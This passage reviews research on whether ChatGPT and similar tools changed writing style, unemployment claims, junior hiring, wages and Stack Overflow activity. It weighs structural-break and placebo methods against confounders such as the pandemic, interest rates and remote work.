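Writing styles drift even without new technology, so any long series of style measurements is likely to bend somewhere. In *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025), Brogly and McElroy illustrate this problem with 451 million headlines and link captions collected from news websites between September 2016 and June 2023. They measured 175 features of each, such as the use of pronouns, numbers and people's names, then tested whether the slope of the daily averages changed after the release of ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot.

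As placebo dates, they used the announcements of earlier language models that few people could have used to write headlines. One was Gopher, which the company DeepMind announced in December 2021 without opening it to the public. The results were:

- 13 features changed after ChatGPT or Copilot and passed the placebo comparison.
- 91 changed after ChatGPT or Copilot, but also after an earlier model, so Brogly and McElroy rejected them.
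- 44 showed no lasting change.

Across the 148 of 175 features counted here, Brogly and McElroy would have reported 104 changes instead of 13 without the placebo dates. They found so many apparent bends partly because they did not correct for autocorrelation, which would have meant fitting hundreds of more complex models and taken too much time and memory.

Even the count of 13 surviving features may be too high. The table listing them has a column for the two main placebo dates, and seven features are marked "Yes" in it. If "Yes" means that the feature also changed significantly at a placebo date, only six features passed both comparisons. The data also end seven months after ChatGPT's release, before em-dashes became more common in either of Czuma's collections. The study is good evidence that headlines did not change immediately, but it provides little evidence about whether they changed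 later.

### When a real bend appears at a placebo date

Hubarava and Ineichen tested five features in four groups of scientific abstracts, comparing the slope change at November 2022 with the slope changes at placebo dates in January 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021. The medRxiv record starts in 2019, so they used only the January 2021 placebo date there. November 2022 had the largest slope change in 19 of the 20 comparisons. But the slope often changed in the same direction at the placebo dates, which they attribute to drift that had already begun.

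For the word "across" in abstracts about AI, the slope changes were as follows, in standard deviations per year:

| Date of assumed break | Slope change |
|---|---|
| January 2018 | 2.98 |
| January 2019 | 3.65 |
| January 2020 | 4.19 |
| January 2021 | 4.80 |
| November 2022 | 6.10 |

The steady increase down the table has another possible explanation. Suppose a series is flat until November 2022 and then rises at a constant rate until April 2026, when these data end. If the analyst assumes a break in January 2018 and fits the later line through to 2026, that line includes the real rise, and the estimated slope change is 38% of the true one. For an assumed break in January 2021, it is 73%. A placebo date can therefore give a large effect, which grows as the date approaches 2022, even if nothing changed before November 2022.

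Whether this happened depends on where the placebo regressions end, which Hubarava and Ineichen do not specify. If the regressions stop before November 2022, the results show earlier drift, but if they continue to 2026, much of the apparent drift may be the later bend. Czuma's placebo test on medRxiv avoids this ambiguity because it uses only preprints from before ChatGPT's release. Brogly and McElroy's rule could wrongly reject a feature that ChatGPT changed, because a bend in November 2022 can also produce a significant slope change at Gopher's date.

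The one exception among the 20 comparisons is syllables per word in statistics abstracts, where the slope changed more at January 2021 than at November 2022. A real bend in November 2022 would not normally produce this pattern, so words in statistics papers may have started getting longer before chatbots were widely available.

### Ordinary words as a control on Stack Exchange

Another way to allow for drift is to compare words that language models favour with words they don't. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, applied this idea to 3.8 million answers written between January 2019 and March 2024 on 170 Stack Exchange sites, excluding Stack Overflow, the best known. He took 56 words, including "crucial", "ensure" and "furthermore", from earlier studies of AI writing and fixed the list before reading any answers.

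Liu then built 1,000 control lists by replacing each marker word with a random word that had been about equally common before 2023. By the second quarter of 2023, the share of answers containing marker words was about 14% above its earlier trend. The control list that rose most was about 7% above its earlier trend, so chance movement in word frequencies is a very unlikely explanation. This comparison needs no placebo date, because the controls come from the same answers in the same months.

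The lists match on frequency but not on tone, so a general move towards formal writing could also raise the marker words. Liu checked this using other formal words, such as "however" and "significant". These fell slightly below trend when every site counted equally, but formal connecting words rose by up to 10% when sites with more answers were given more weight, which makes the contrast with the marker list less clear. The word "ensure" also contributes a good deal to the rise in marker words, although the others still rose by 10%.

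The rise was very uneven across sites. Liu ranked the sites by how often people had edited answers before ChatGPT's release. On the least edited third of sites, the marker words rose by about 29% relative to the controls, while on the most edited third they did not rise. He had not planned this comparison and found the pattern by testing 15 characteristics of the sites. The pattern held up well when he repeatedly split the sites into random halves, but other researchers should test it on another platform.

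Editors' removal of AI-like words can't explain all of the pattern, because Liu also found it among answers that nobody had ever edited. People who habitually revise their own answers may have used ChatGPT less, but Liu had no data on who used it, so he can't tell.

### Forty-four years of conference papers

In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues analysed all 14,262 papers they could obtain from CHI, the largest conference on how people interact with computers, from 1982 to 2026. They fitted two separate lines to each measure's annual figures and chose the break year that gave the smallest squared error, rather than fixing the break at ChatGPT's release. Each line had to cover at least three years.

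The trend broke in 2021 for the share of long words and in 2022 for average word length. Authors submit papers in the September before the conference, so the 2024 papers were the first whose authors could have used ChatGPT. The three-year minimum did not rule out a break in 2024. Kosch and colleagues conclude that AI accelerated a change that was already under way.

A model with only one break may combine two changes, however. A standard readability score, on which higher numbers mean easier text, shows why:

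| Conference year | Reading ease |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 32.3 |
| 2021 | 30.8 |
| 2022 | 29.2 |
| 2023 | 28.3 |
| 2024 | 26.5 |
| 2025 | 23.6 |
| 2026 | 18.6 |

The score fell by about 1.3 points a year from 2020 to 2023, and by about 3.2 points a year over the next three years. Papers written with ChatGPT cannot have caused the first decline, but AI could explain why the second was so much faster. An analyst who fixed the date at November 2022 would risk attributing both declines to AI.

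CHI also replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, which could have affected how people wrote. Papers got longer, but between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, average word length rose by almost the same amount in short and long papers. The new limit may still have contributed to the earlier break.

To judge whether the recent changes were unusual, Kosch and colleagues compared 2024–2026 with 2021–2023, then made the same comparison for every earlier pair of neighbouring three-year periods. Of the 14 measures in their main comparison, 12 changed more than in any of the 37 earlier comparisons. If the recent period were no different from the others, a given measure would have about a one in 38 chance of changing most in the latest comparison. The 12 results aren't independent, because several measures depend on word length, but ordinary drift is still an unlikely explanation. The conference's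 rapid growth is harder to rule out, since it brought in many new authors.

Kosch and colleagues also trained a simple program to tell papers from 2021–2023 apart from those from 2024–2026, using only words such as "of", "the" and "while". On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.86, compared with 0.58 for a placebo split at 2014. Because such words reveal little about a paper's subject, the higher score shows that the style of the papers had changed, not just their topics.

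### Why the dates differ

The em-dash became more common at CHI much later than elsewhere. Its frequency, counting all the ways of typing a dash between words, stayed between 0.68 and 1.41 per 1,000 words until 2025, then reached 2.08 in 2026. Kosch and colleagues treat this break as provisional because 2026 is the only data point after it. On Stack Exchange, AI-associated vocabulary began to rise in the first quarter of 2023, so no single year marks the end of the pre-AI period in all of these series.

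Part of the difference comes from how databases record dates. In *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), Kousha and Thelwall tracked 12 AI-associated words in six databases of academic papers. In most of them, the words became slightly more common in 2023 and much more common in 2024. In OpenAlex, the increase came in 2023 but not in 2024. Kousha and Thelwall suggest that OpenAlex uses the first date it finds for a paper, often that of a preprint, which can be about a year before formal publication. The same change in writing can therefore produce breaks a year apart in different databases.

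How researchers choose the words can also affect the estimated break date. Kousha and Thelwall took seven of their 12 words from earlier research and found the other five themselves, keeping only candidates whose frequency had clearly jumped in 2024. A 2024 break in those five is therefore not independent evidence of when writing changed, though this may be a reasonable way to find AI-associated words. Liu's fixed list is safer because he chose it before looking at the answers he tested.

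A marker can also lose its connection with AI. At CHI, the word "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. Authors probably learned to avoid a word that had become notorious, or newer models used it less, so the fall is not good evidence that researchers stopped using AI. The em-dash is now at least as well known as a sign of AI, and its frequency could fall for the same reasons.

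### What writing style reveals about human influence

Even if AI caused the whole rise in em-dashes, the earlier objection to adoption figures would still apply, because people can use AI without losing influence. A congressional aide might ask a chatbot to write a release from a one-line prompt and publish the result unread. Another might choose the position, arguments and quotations, write a full draft, and ask the chatbot to shorten it. Both releases could contain the same number of em-dashes.

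Kousha and Thelwall cite earlier work by Kousha, which found that 80% of the acknowledgments of ChatGPT in academic papers concerned editing and proofreading. If AI use in papers generally followed this pattern, most of the change in style would reflect help with wording. It may not, because authors are probably more willing to admit that AI corrected their grammar than that it wrote their argument.

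AI editing could even increase some people's influence. A researcher who struggles to write in English may be able to publish findings that journals would otherwise reject because of the writing, and Kousha and Thelwall welcome the technology for this reason. A series based on style would not distinguish these papers from papers whose authors left the thinking to a chatbot.

Style is still worth watching because people who accept an AI system's wording may also accept its emphasis, framing and omissions, which can affect what readers believe. A sharp bend in style therefore gives researchers a reason to investigate who is deciding the content, and a rough idea of which period to examine. If there is no bend, there is less reason for concern, but some remains because authors can remove the obvious signs of AI from a text without ever questioning its content.

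Comparing drafts with published texts would provide a more direct indicator. For each release, a congressional office could record whether a person or a chatbot first proposed the main claims, and how many of the chatbot's claims staff changed or rejected. If staff rejected one claim in five for a year and then almost none, they may have stopped checking, or the chatbot may have become better at predicting what they wanted. A version of the rubber-stamping test described earlier, with planted claims that contradict the member's stated position, would help distinguish the two explanations.

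## Unemployment claims in occupations exposed to AI

Claims for unemployment insurance provide a monthly record of job losses, which makes them a natural series to search for a bend. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) examine these claims in the United States and conclude that unemployment risk in the occupations most exposed to AI began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release.

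### From weekly claims to a monthly risk

Every month, state agencies report how many people are claiming unemployment benefits in one survey week, sorted by the occupation they last worked in. The reports distinguish 22 broad occupational groups, such as construction or office support. Frank and colleagues combine these counts with annual employment figures:

risk = (4 × claimants) / (4 × claimants + people employed)

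Multiplying by 4 scales one week of claims up to a month. If a state has 1,000 claimants who last worked in offices and 96,000 employed office workers, the risk is 4%. Most people who claim in one week also claim in the next, so the multiplication probably overstates the share of workers affected. It should hardly change the dates of any breaks, because it raises every month's figure by nearly the same factor.

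The series covers the 130 months from January 2015 to October 2025. To measure exposure to AI, Frank and colleagues use published ratings of whether a language model could at least halve the time each work task takes. Each occupation group's score is the average over its occupations, and the scores range from 0.07 for construction to 0.74 for computer and mathematical work. They divide the 22 groups into quintiles, from least to most exposed.

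Some states' reports have gaps. From January 2020 to October 2025, California reported no construction claimants in 54 of the 70 months, and Delaware reported none in any month. Frank and colleagues leave such cases out, so the set of states behind the average varies from month to month, which could shift the average even if risk stayed the same in every state. As a check, they removed the four states with the most gaps or the oddest trends, and risk in the most exposed occupations still began to rise before ChatGPT's release.

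### The estimated break dates

Frank and colleagues searched each quintile separately for changes in the average of the logarithm of risk. They used the dynamic programming method described earlier, required every segment to last at least 12 months, and let the Bayesian information criterion choose between zero and ten breaks. The search found these dates:

| Exposure to AI | Before the pandemic | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
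|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | May 2017 | April | April | April | None |
| Second | April 2016, September 2017 | April | April | April | None |
| Third | September 2017 | April | April | April | June |
| Fourth | March 2018 | April | April | April | April |
| Highest fifth | April 2018 | April | April | April | April |

The April 2020 break marks the surge in claims at the start of the pandemic. Frank and colleagues attribute the next two breaks to continuing disruption and the early recovery. Only the three most exposed quintiles have a break in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and they say that risk flattened or fell at that point. On their reading, the breaks don't support the idea that ChatGPT set off a rise in unemployment.

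### How the 12-month rule may have set the dates

From April 2020 onwards, 12 of the 13 gaps between neighbouring breaks in the table are exactly 12 months, the shortest gap the search allowed. Frank and colleagues don't discuss this regularity, but it suggests that the minimum gap determined some of the break dates.

The model can only fit flat segments. Suppose a series jumps in April 2020 and then declines smoothly for two years. The decline contains no further break, but the model has to approximate it with a series of flat steps. Replacing one flat segment with two of equal length removes three-quarters of the squared error around a steady decline, so the search will keep adding steps until the 12-month minimum segment length stops it. If claims fell fastest soon after their peak, a shorter first step would have fitted better, but the minimum ruled it out. With an 18-month minimum, the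 April 2021 break would have to move or disappear, while the April 2020 break would almost certainly remain under any reasonable setting.

The information criterion does little to prevent extra steps. By the earlier calculation, another break in a 130-month series has to cut the remaining squared error by only about 7% if the monthly errors are independent. If neighbouring errors had a correlation of 0.6, the series would carry about as much information as 33 independent months, and the same criterion would require a cut of about 19%.

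Seasons may also have influenced the break dates. Unemployment claims usually rise in winter and fall in spring, when outdoor work resumes, so a model without seasonal terms will tend to place a downward step in spring. Frank and colleagues describe no seasonal adjustment for this search. Of the 24 breaks in the table, 19 are in April. The pandemic explains five of those, and the 12-month rule could explain most of the others. But of the seven breaks that neither accounts for, five are between March and June.

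The lack of a 2023 break in the two least exposed quintiles is also weaker evidence than it looks, because these quintiles include the most seasonal occupations and their series are noisier. The published scores imply that the model's squared error is about two and a half times as large in the lowest quintile as in the highest. The method could therefore detect a break in risk among office workers but miss a change of the same percentage among construction workers.

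### What happened to risk at each break

The model's segments have no slope, so a break can only be a step up or down. The April 2022 break was probably a step down, because the 12 months before it included part of the recovery from the pandemic and the 12 months after it were close to the low point. This break appears in all five quintiles, construction included. It shows that the pandemic surge had ended, but it doesn't date the start of a rise in claims in exposed occupations.

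By the same reasoning, the 2023 break in the most exposed quintile was almost certainly a step up. Average risk was higher in 2023–25 than in 2022 in 20 of the 22 groups, and the increase was 87% in computer and mathematical occupations. Frank and colleagues can still be right that risk stopped rising after early 2023, since it could have settled at a higher level. The actual increase may have come before April 2023, because that was the earliest possible break date after April 2022 in the search. It would therefore be no safer to blame ChatGPT by describing the break as a lasting increase five months after its release.

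A different analysis gives better evidence for an early start. For each quarter, Frank and colleagues estimated the percentage difference in risk between a fully exposed and an unexposed occupation. Risk in the exposed occupation was usually 20% to 80% lower. The gap widened in 2020–21, narrowed sharply from early 2022, and disappeared in some quarters of 2023–25. The narrowing remains after seasonal adjustment, and the early rise also appears with three other measures of exposure.

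A more informative search would use the monthly difference between the most and least exposed quintiles, include seasonal terms, allow the slope to change, and set its threshold by simulation. Repeating the search with several minimum segment lengths would show which break dates depend on that choice.

### The pandemic makes 2022 a misleading reference year

Unemployment risk surged in 2020, fell to a trough in early 2022 and then rose again. In 21 of the 22 groups, the 2022 average was below the 2015–19 average, so a comparison with 2022 starts from an unusually good year for workers. Frank and colleagues publish the averages for each period, and the last column follows from them:

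| Occupational group | 2015–19 | 2020–21 | 2022 | 2023–25 | Change from 2022 | Change from 2015–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.8% | 6.4% | 2.4% | 4.6% | +87% | +19% |
| Office support | 3.3% | 9.2% | 2.6% | 3.2% | +22% | −3% |
| Business and finance | 3.1% | 5.7% | 1.9% | 2.7% | +39% | −15% |
| Architecture and engineering | 3.4% | 7.6% | 2.0% | 2.9% | +47% | −14% |
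| Healthcare practitioners | 1.3% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% | +8% | −15% |
| Food preparation | 2.7% | 15.5% | 2.2% | 2.5% | +9% | −9% |
| Construction | 11.8% | 16.9% | 8.4% | 8.8% | +5% | −25% |

All four exposed groups at the top of the table seem to have deteriorated badly when the reference year is 2022, but only computer and mathematical work is riskier than before when the reference period is 2015–19. Business and finance has improved by the same amount as healthcare practice, which AI could affect much less.

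The table also complicates the claim that the deterioration came before ChatGPT. Some rise from the 2022 trough would have been a return to normal, because risk in computer work was still well below its pre-pandemic level that year and was also low relative to risk in food preparation or construction. Risk may have started rising in early 2022, but it exceeded its pre-pandemic level, in both absolute and relative terms, only in the 2023–25 average.

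The simplest way to handle the pandemic months is to exclude them. Dropping March 2020 to December 2021 removes 22 of the 130 months, but it keeps the 2022 trough, which would then look like a level shift. Dropping 2022 as well removes most of the months needed to tell whether the change began before or after November.

Another option is to model the shock as a jump that fades. If the extra risk halves every six months, one-sixteenth of it is left after two years. This would fit the surge and much of the recovery. But a fading shock returns risk to its old level and no lower, so the analyst needs another term for the unusually strong job market of 2022. Each added term makes it easier to misattribute an effect of AI to something else.

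With a control series, the analyst doesn't have to assume a shape for the pandemic's effect, but the method works only if the pandemic affected both series similarly. Average risk in 2020–21 was 5.7 times its earlier level in food preparation but only 1.7 times in computer work, partly because programmers could work from home. Subtracting one series from the other would leave a large pandemic effect and a later rebound. It seems wisest to report results with and without the pandemic months and with more than one control group, and to distrust any break date that changes across these versions.

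### Interest rates as a competing shock

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. To test whether rising rates could explain the narrowing gap, Frank and colleagues ran regressions on every available combination of occupational group, state and month. One term measures how much the relationship between exposure and risk changed from December 2022 onwards.

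If the regression doesn't allow interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently, this term is 0.261 and highly significant. Because the outcome is a logarithm, this means that risk in a fully exposed occupation was about 71% below that in an unexposed one before ChatGPT's release, and only 47% below it afterwards. A researcher who considered ChatGPT but not interest rates would conclude that exposed workers had lost much of their advantage because of AI.

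Frank and colleagues then let the effect of exposure vary with the interest rate. The post-release term became −0.110 and was no longer significant. Together, the terms for a separate effect on exposed workers after ChatGPT's release added less than 0.001 to the share of variation the regression explained.

Frank and colleagues recognise that this result can't rule out AI as a cause. The interest rate exceeded 3% in only two months before ChatGPT's release, October and November 2022, and stayed above that level afterwards. The data therefore include almost no months of high rates before the release and no months of low rates after it. Frank and colleagues regard this overlap as their central point, because a study that dates the effect of AI to November 2022 will attribute the effects of higher rates to AI.

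With predictors this similar, whichever one enters the regression last will seem to add little. Adding all the interest-rate interaction terms after the post-release exposure term raises the explained share only from 0.395 to 0.399. That increase is very small, though larger than the one from adding the exposure term last.

These regressions also have no term for the pandemic. Interest rates were close to zero from spring 2020 until early 2022, the same period in which remote work protected many exposed employees. The pandemic may therefore explain part of the apparent connection between low rates and a wide exposure gap. Rerunning the regressions without 2020 and 2021 would help show how much.

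The size of the interest-rate effect is uncertain for another reason. Frank and colleagues calculate that risk in a fully exposed occupation is 66% lower than in an unexposed one at a zero interest rate and 19% lower at 5%, which would account for most of the narrowing. However, the regression without the rate interaction gives the average gap before and after the release, and the fuller regression implies nearly the same two averages, as it should, only if the interest rate enters as a difference from its average of about 2%. In that case, the risk should be about 76% lower at a zero rate and 43% lower at 5%, so exposed workers would still have a substantial advantage at the higher rate. The −0.110 estimate would also describe the effect of ChatGPT's release at a 2% interest rate, which is lower than any rate in the later data.

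More data may help separate the explanations, because rates have since come down. If high rates caused the narrowing, exposed workers' advantage should grow again as rates fall. Lower rates should make less difference if AI caused the narrowing.

Other things besides interest rates also changed in 2022. Frank and colleagues note that job advertisements for software developers peaked early that year after a pandemic hiring boom. A change in tax law also made programmers more expensive to employ by requiring US companies to deduct software development costs over five years instead of all at once. Frank and colleagues treat the tax explanation as a hypothesis and do not claim that any of these causes was decisive.

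### Young workers who never appear in the claims

Unemployment claims miss people who have not yet found a first job, because they usually don't qualify for benefits. If companies used AI to do the work of beginners and stopped hiring them, the claims series might not change at all.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, look for this effect in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

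Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there were no widespread job losses overall. The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them. The rate at which they left or lost their jobs fell in both exposed and unexposed occupations. This result and a fairly flat claims series could therefore both be correct.

A general cause such as interest rates doesn't easily explain the age pattern, because it should also affect older staff in the same occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested interest rates more directly by controlling for how strongly each occupation responds to them. In a longer-running sample of firms, the estimated loss for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with the least exposed fifth, was 17.9 percentage points without this control and 17.8 with it. They caution that the measure of responsiveness comes from rate changes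 before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

Their dates also need care, because they fixed the comparison at November 2022 rather than searching for a break. In the longer sample, the relative position of exposed young workers rose by about 13 points from its 2018–19 level to a peak in mid-2020. It then fell back to the 2018–19 level by November 2022 and was about 17 points below it by mid-2026.

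These figures show no sign that the decline accelerated when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It averaged about 5.5 points a year before then and 4.7 points a year afterwards. A search for one change of slope would probably place it at the 2020 peak. The stronger argument for an AI effect is that the decline continued after the pandemic gain had gone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if exposed jobs were only returning to normal, the fall should have stopped in late 2022. Instead, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, a period when rates were no longer rising.

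Education is the most serious alternative explanation in the paper's tests. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the loss from 18 to 9 points and leaves it only marginally significant. This control may remove part of AI's real effect, since language models are good at much of what people learn at university. It may also remove the effect of a worse graduate job market unrelated to AI. The two effects are hard to separate in these data because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

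The payroll firms may not represent the country either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13.2 points in the ADP data but by only 2.2 points in a large government survey. The survey estimate's 95% interval ranges from a widening of 5.5 points to a narrowing of 1.1 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early descriptive indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

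Frank and colleagues tried to fill the gap in the claims data with 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates of 2021 and 2022 entered the jobs most exposed to AI less often than earlier classes had at the same stage, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT's release. But these graduates were also less likely to enter well-paid jobs of all kinds. This suggests a poor job market for graduates, consistent with the effect of the education control in the payroll study.

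Their LinkedIn data also show how incomplete recent records can mislead. At first, 2023 graduates who went into exposed jobs appeared to have searched longer than their classmates, reversing the earlier pattern, but only because the data followed recent classes for a shorter period. When Frank and colleagues counted only jobs that began within 12 months for every class, the 2023 graduates in exposed jobs had again found work faster.

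### Wages before and after ChatGPT

Employers can also respond to AI by paying less without dismissing anyone. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares the wages of more and less exposed occupations within the same industry, with 2022 as the reference year. It uses annual US government data from 2018 to 2025 on industries that rely on office and professional work.

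Before 2022, wage trends did not differ systematically between more and less exposed occupations. By 2025, going from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure was associated with a 4.9% decline in wages. The estimated decline was larger in 2024, at 6.7%, and was not statistically significant in 2023. Azar and colleagues found no detectable change in employment.

The comparison within industries removes any effect of interest rates that was the same across an industry such as software, but not a shock that hit programmers in every industry. Azar and colleagues therefore also used online career records and job advertisements to compare workers in the same broader occupation whose detailed tasks differed. The decline in starting wages remained when they allowed for a separate national shock to each occupation in each year.

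In those records, people in exposed jobs also became less likely to move directly to another employer. The annual rate of such moves fell by 2.8 percentage points, or 29% of its earlier average, with no significant rise in moves out of work. Workers who stay in a job because they have fewer alternatives have lost bargaining power without filing an unemployment claim.

Because this study uses annual data with 2022 as the reference year, its regression can't distinguish a change that began in early 2022 from one that began that November. In the government data, the average wage decline after 2022 ranges from roughly 1% to 7% depending on how occupations are weighted, though it is statistically significant under every weighting method.

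### The case for remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, propose that remote work explains the shortage of junior jobs better than AI does. People can do many of the jobs that AI could affect from home, and a manager may find a beginner harder to train at a distance. They analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025.

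When Lambert and Schindler tested AI exposure and suitability for remote work separately, an increase of two standard deviations in either was associated with a drop of about 5 percentage points by 2025 in the share of new hires who were junior. When they included both in one regression, the effect of suitability for remote work remained, but the effect of AI exposure shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

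The timing gives this explanation some support. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an article in the work and economics newsletter *Forked Lightning*, emphasises that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022 in all four countries, again before ChatGPT. Economists at the New York Fed also find that youth unemployment rose before AI spread widely, and that remote work contributed to the rise. But remote work became common in the spring of 2020, two years before the relative decline in junior hiring began. Supporters of the remote-work explanation need to account for that delay, perhaps by pointing to the hiring boom of 2021.

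Brynjolfsson and colleagues got a different result. In their payroll data, controlling for remote work reduced the loss for young workers in the most exposed jobs only from 18 to 15 points. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring. The results may differ because they identified junior workers by age, while Lambert and Schindler used job seniority. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which remote work can't easily explain.

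Research on pay is equally divided. Azar and colleagues' estimates change little when they control for remote work. *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (Temple University, 2026) describes research by the economist Joshua Mask that finds lower pay for new workers in remote-friendly occupations but no consistent negative effect of AI exposure.

A regression that includes both remote work and AI exposure may not separate their effects. Because the two overlap, the one measured more accurately can be credited with both effects. Data on remote work often come from what employers offer in job advertisements, while most AI exposure scores rate what a model could do in principle. A weaker coefficient on AI exposure could partly reflect this difference in measurement.

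### Anticipation and slow adoption

Employers might have cut hiring before ChatGPT's release because they expected AI to improve. Language models were already getting better, and GitHub's Copilot, which suggests computer code, became publicly available in June 2022. Frank and colleagues reply that Copilot could have affected programmers but not the office, engineering and legal workers whose unemployment risk rose at about the same time. They also cite an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of what AI could do revised their beliefs about automation but did not change their hiring plans to match.

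A second problem with the anticipation explanation is that unemployment risk levelled off in the national claims data as AI spread. If employers had acted early on an expectation that later came true, risk should have kept worsening. In Alaska, California and Washington, however, risk in computer and mathematical work rose after ChatGPT's release, and Frank and colleagues accept that AI may have contributed there.

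If adoption was slow, few firms used AI enough in 2023 to need fewer people, so any effect should instead appear later and grow. The early rise in claims would then be irrelevant to AI's effect, and a flat national series up to October 2025 would be weak evidence about 2026. The widening gap in the payroll data fits this account better than the claims do. But anticipation and slow adoption together could make almost any break date consistent with an AI effect, so both explanations need separate evidence of what employers expected or used.

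The same caution applies to rival explanations such as higher interest rates. The Budget Lab at Yale measured a shift in the mix of US occupations that had begun in 2021, before interest rates rose and before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates may have added to that shift, but they can't have started it.

Frank and colleagues argue that researchers need records linking workers to firms' actual use of AI. The closest study they cite compares firms that advertised jobs dedicated to generative AI with firms that did not, and finds that junior employment fell from 2023 at the firms that advertised such jobs. In the study's overall figures, though, junior employment had already stopped growing relative to senior employment in mid-2022. A national rise in interest rates could more easily explain a bend in the overall trend than a divergence between the two groups, although firms that recruit AI specialists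 may differ from others in many ways.

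## Questions asked on Stack Overflow and Reddit

AI's effect appears in employment records only after employers have responded to it. Questions posted online can show a change in behaviour sooner, because a programmer who asks a chatbot for help with code no longer needs to ask another programmer. Fewer public questions would mean that people relied less on each other and that fewer answers entered an archive where anyone can read, correct and vote on them, though it wouldn't prove that people had lost control of their work. Researchers have found a steep fall in questions on Stack Overflow, the largest question-and-answer site for programmers, but no clear fall in the advice communities of Reddit, a general discussion site.

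### Several bends in one series

The trend in Stack Overflow's question count changed several times before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025), a newsletter article, dates the start of the decline to about 2014, when moderators began closing more questions and closing them faster. Questions jumped in March 2020, as lockdowns separated programmers from the colleagues they normally asked. The decline was faster from June 2020, and faster still after ChatGPT's release. By May 2025, the monthly count had fallen to its level in 2009, soon after the site launched.

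The estimated effect of ChatGPT depends on where the "before" period starts. A trend line fitted from spring 2020 begins at a peak and slopes steeply down, so part of the later drop in questions looks like a continuation of that trend. A line fitted to the years before the pandemic is flatter, so the estimated effect of ChatGPT is larger.

Two events after the release also complicate the series. On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT came out, Stack Overflow (2022) banned posts written with it. Most of these posts were answers, but The Decoder's *stack overflow bans chatgpt posts for incorrect content* reports that the ban covered every part of the site except users' "about me" texts. From June to August 2023, many of the site's volunteer moderators went on strike after the company restricted how they could remove suspected AI-written posts.

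The ban was a response to ChatGPT, so it isn't an independent cause, but it could have lowered the count for reasons other than people preferring a chatbot. Moderators deleted AI-written posts and may have driven away people they wrongly accused of using AI. A monthly series can't separate the effect of the ban from that of the release, since both first affect the December figure. The strike could have raised the count, because moderators on strike delete fewer posts, or lowered it, because their absence may discourage regular users.

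### Comparing Stack Overflow with other sites

The most cited estimate comes from del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*. They counted questions and answers together. Weekly posts fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, then to about 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release. At the earlier rate of about 7,000 a year, that last fall would have taken nearly three years. (The paper says more than five, which its own figures don't support.)

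To separate ChatGPT's effect from other influences, they compared Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and a Chinese site for programmers, because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in both countries. The other two were mathematics sites, because the free version of ChatGPT was still poor at mathematics. Over the first six months, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% relative to these sites. The gap widened to about 25% by the end of April 2023, the figure that most later work quotes.

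The 2023 preprint by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, reported a 16% fall. The headline figure is larger in the final paper mainly because that version emphasises the gap at the end of the period instead of the average. For questions alone, the average fall was 10%, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 1%. Much of the evidence from the first six months therefore concerns people who stopped answering, as well as people who stopped asking.

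The weekly estimates began a steady decline about eight weeks after the release, which suggests gradual adoption. If the ban had been driving people away, the decline would probably have started in December.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call 25% a lower bound because ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the comparison sites too. That is correct only if nothing else reduced posting on Stack Overflow alone, and the site's ban on AI-written answers may have done so. In *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, a forum discussion among Python programmers, a contributor explains that the ban never applied to the whole Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow and the mathematics sites. Each site decided for itself. Moderators may have deleted AI-written answers on Stack Overflow while similar answers stayed up elsewhere, which would fit Liu's finding that AI-favoured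 vocabulary rose on other sites in the network.

Rising interest rates, which hit American technology companies hard in 2022, are another possible cause of the drop in questions. Programmers who lose their jobs or stop starting new projects have fewer questions to ask. This slump would not show up on any of the four comparison sites, because they serve either mathematicians or programmers in Russia and China.

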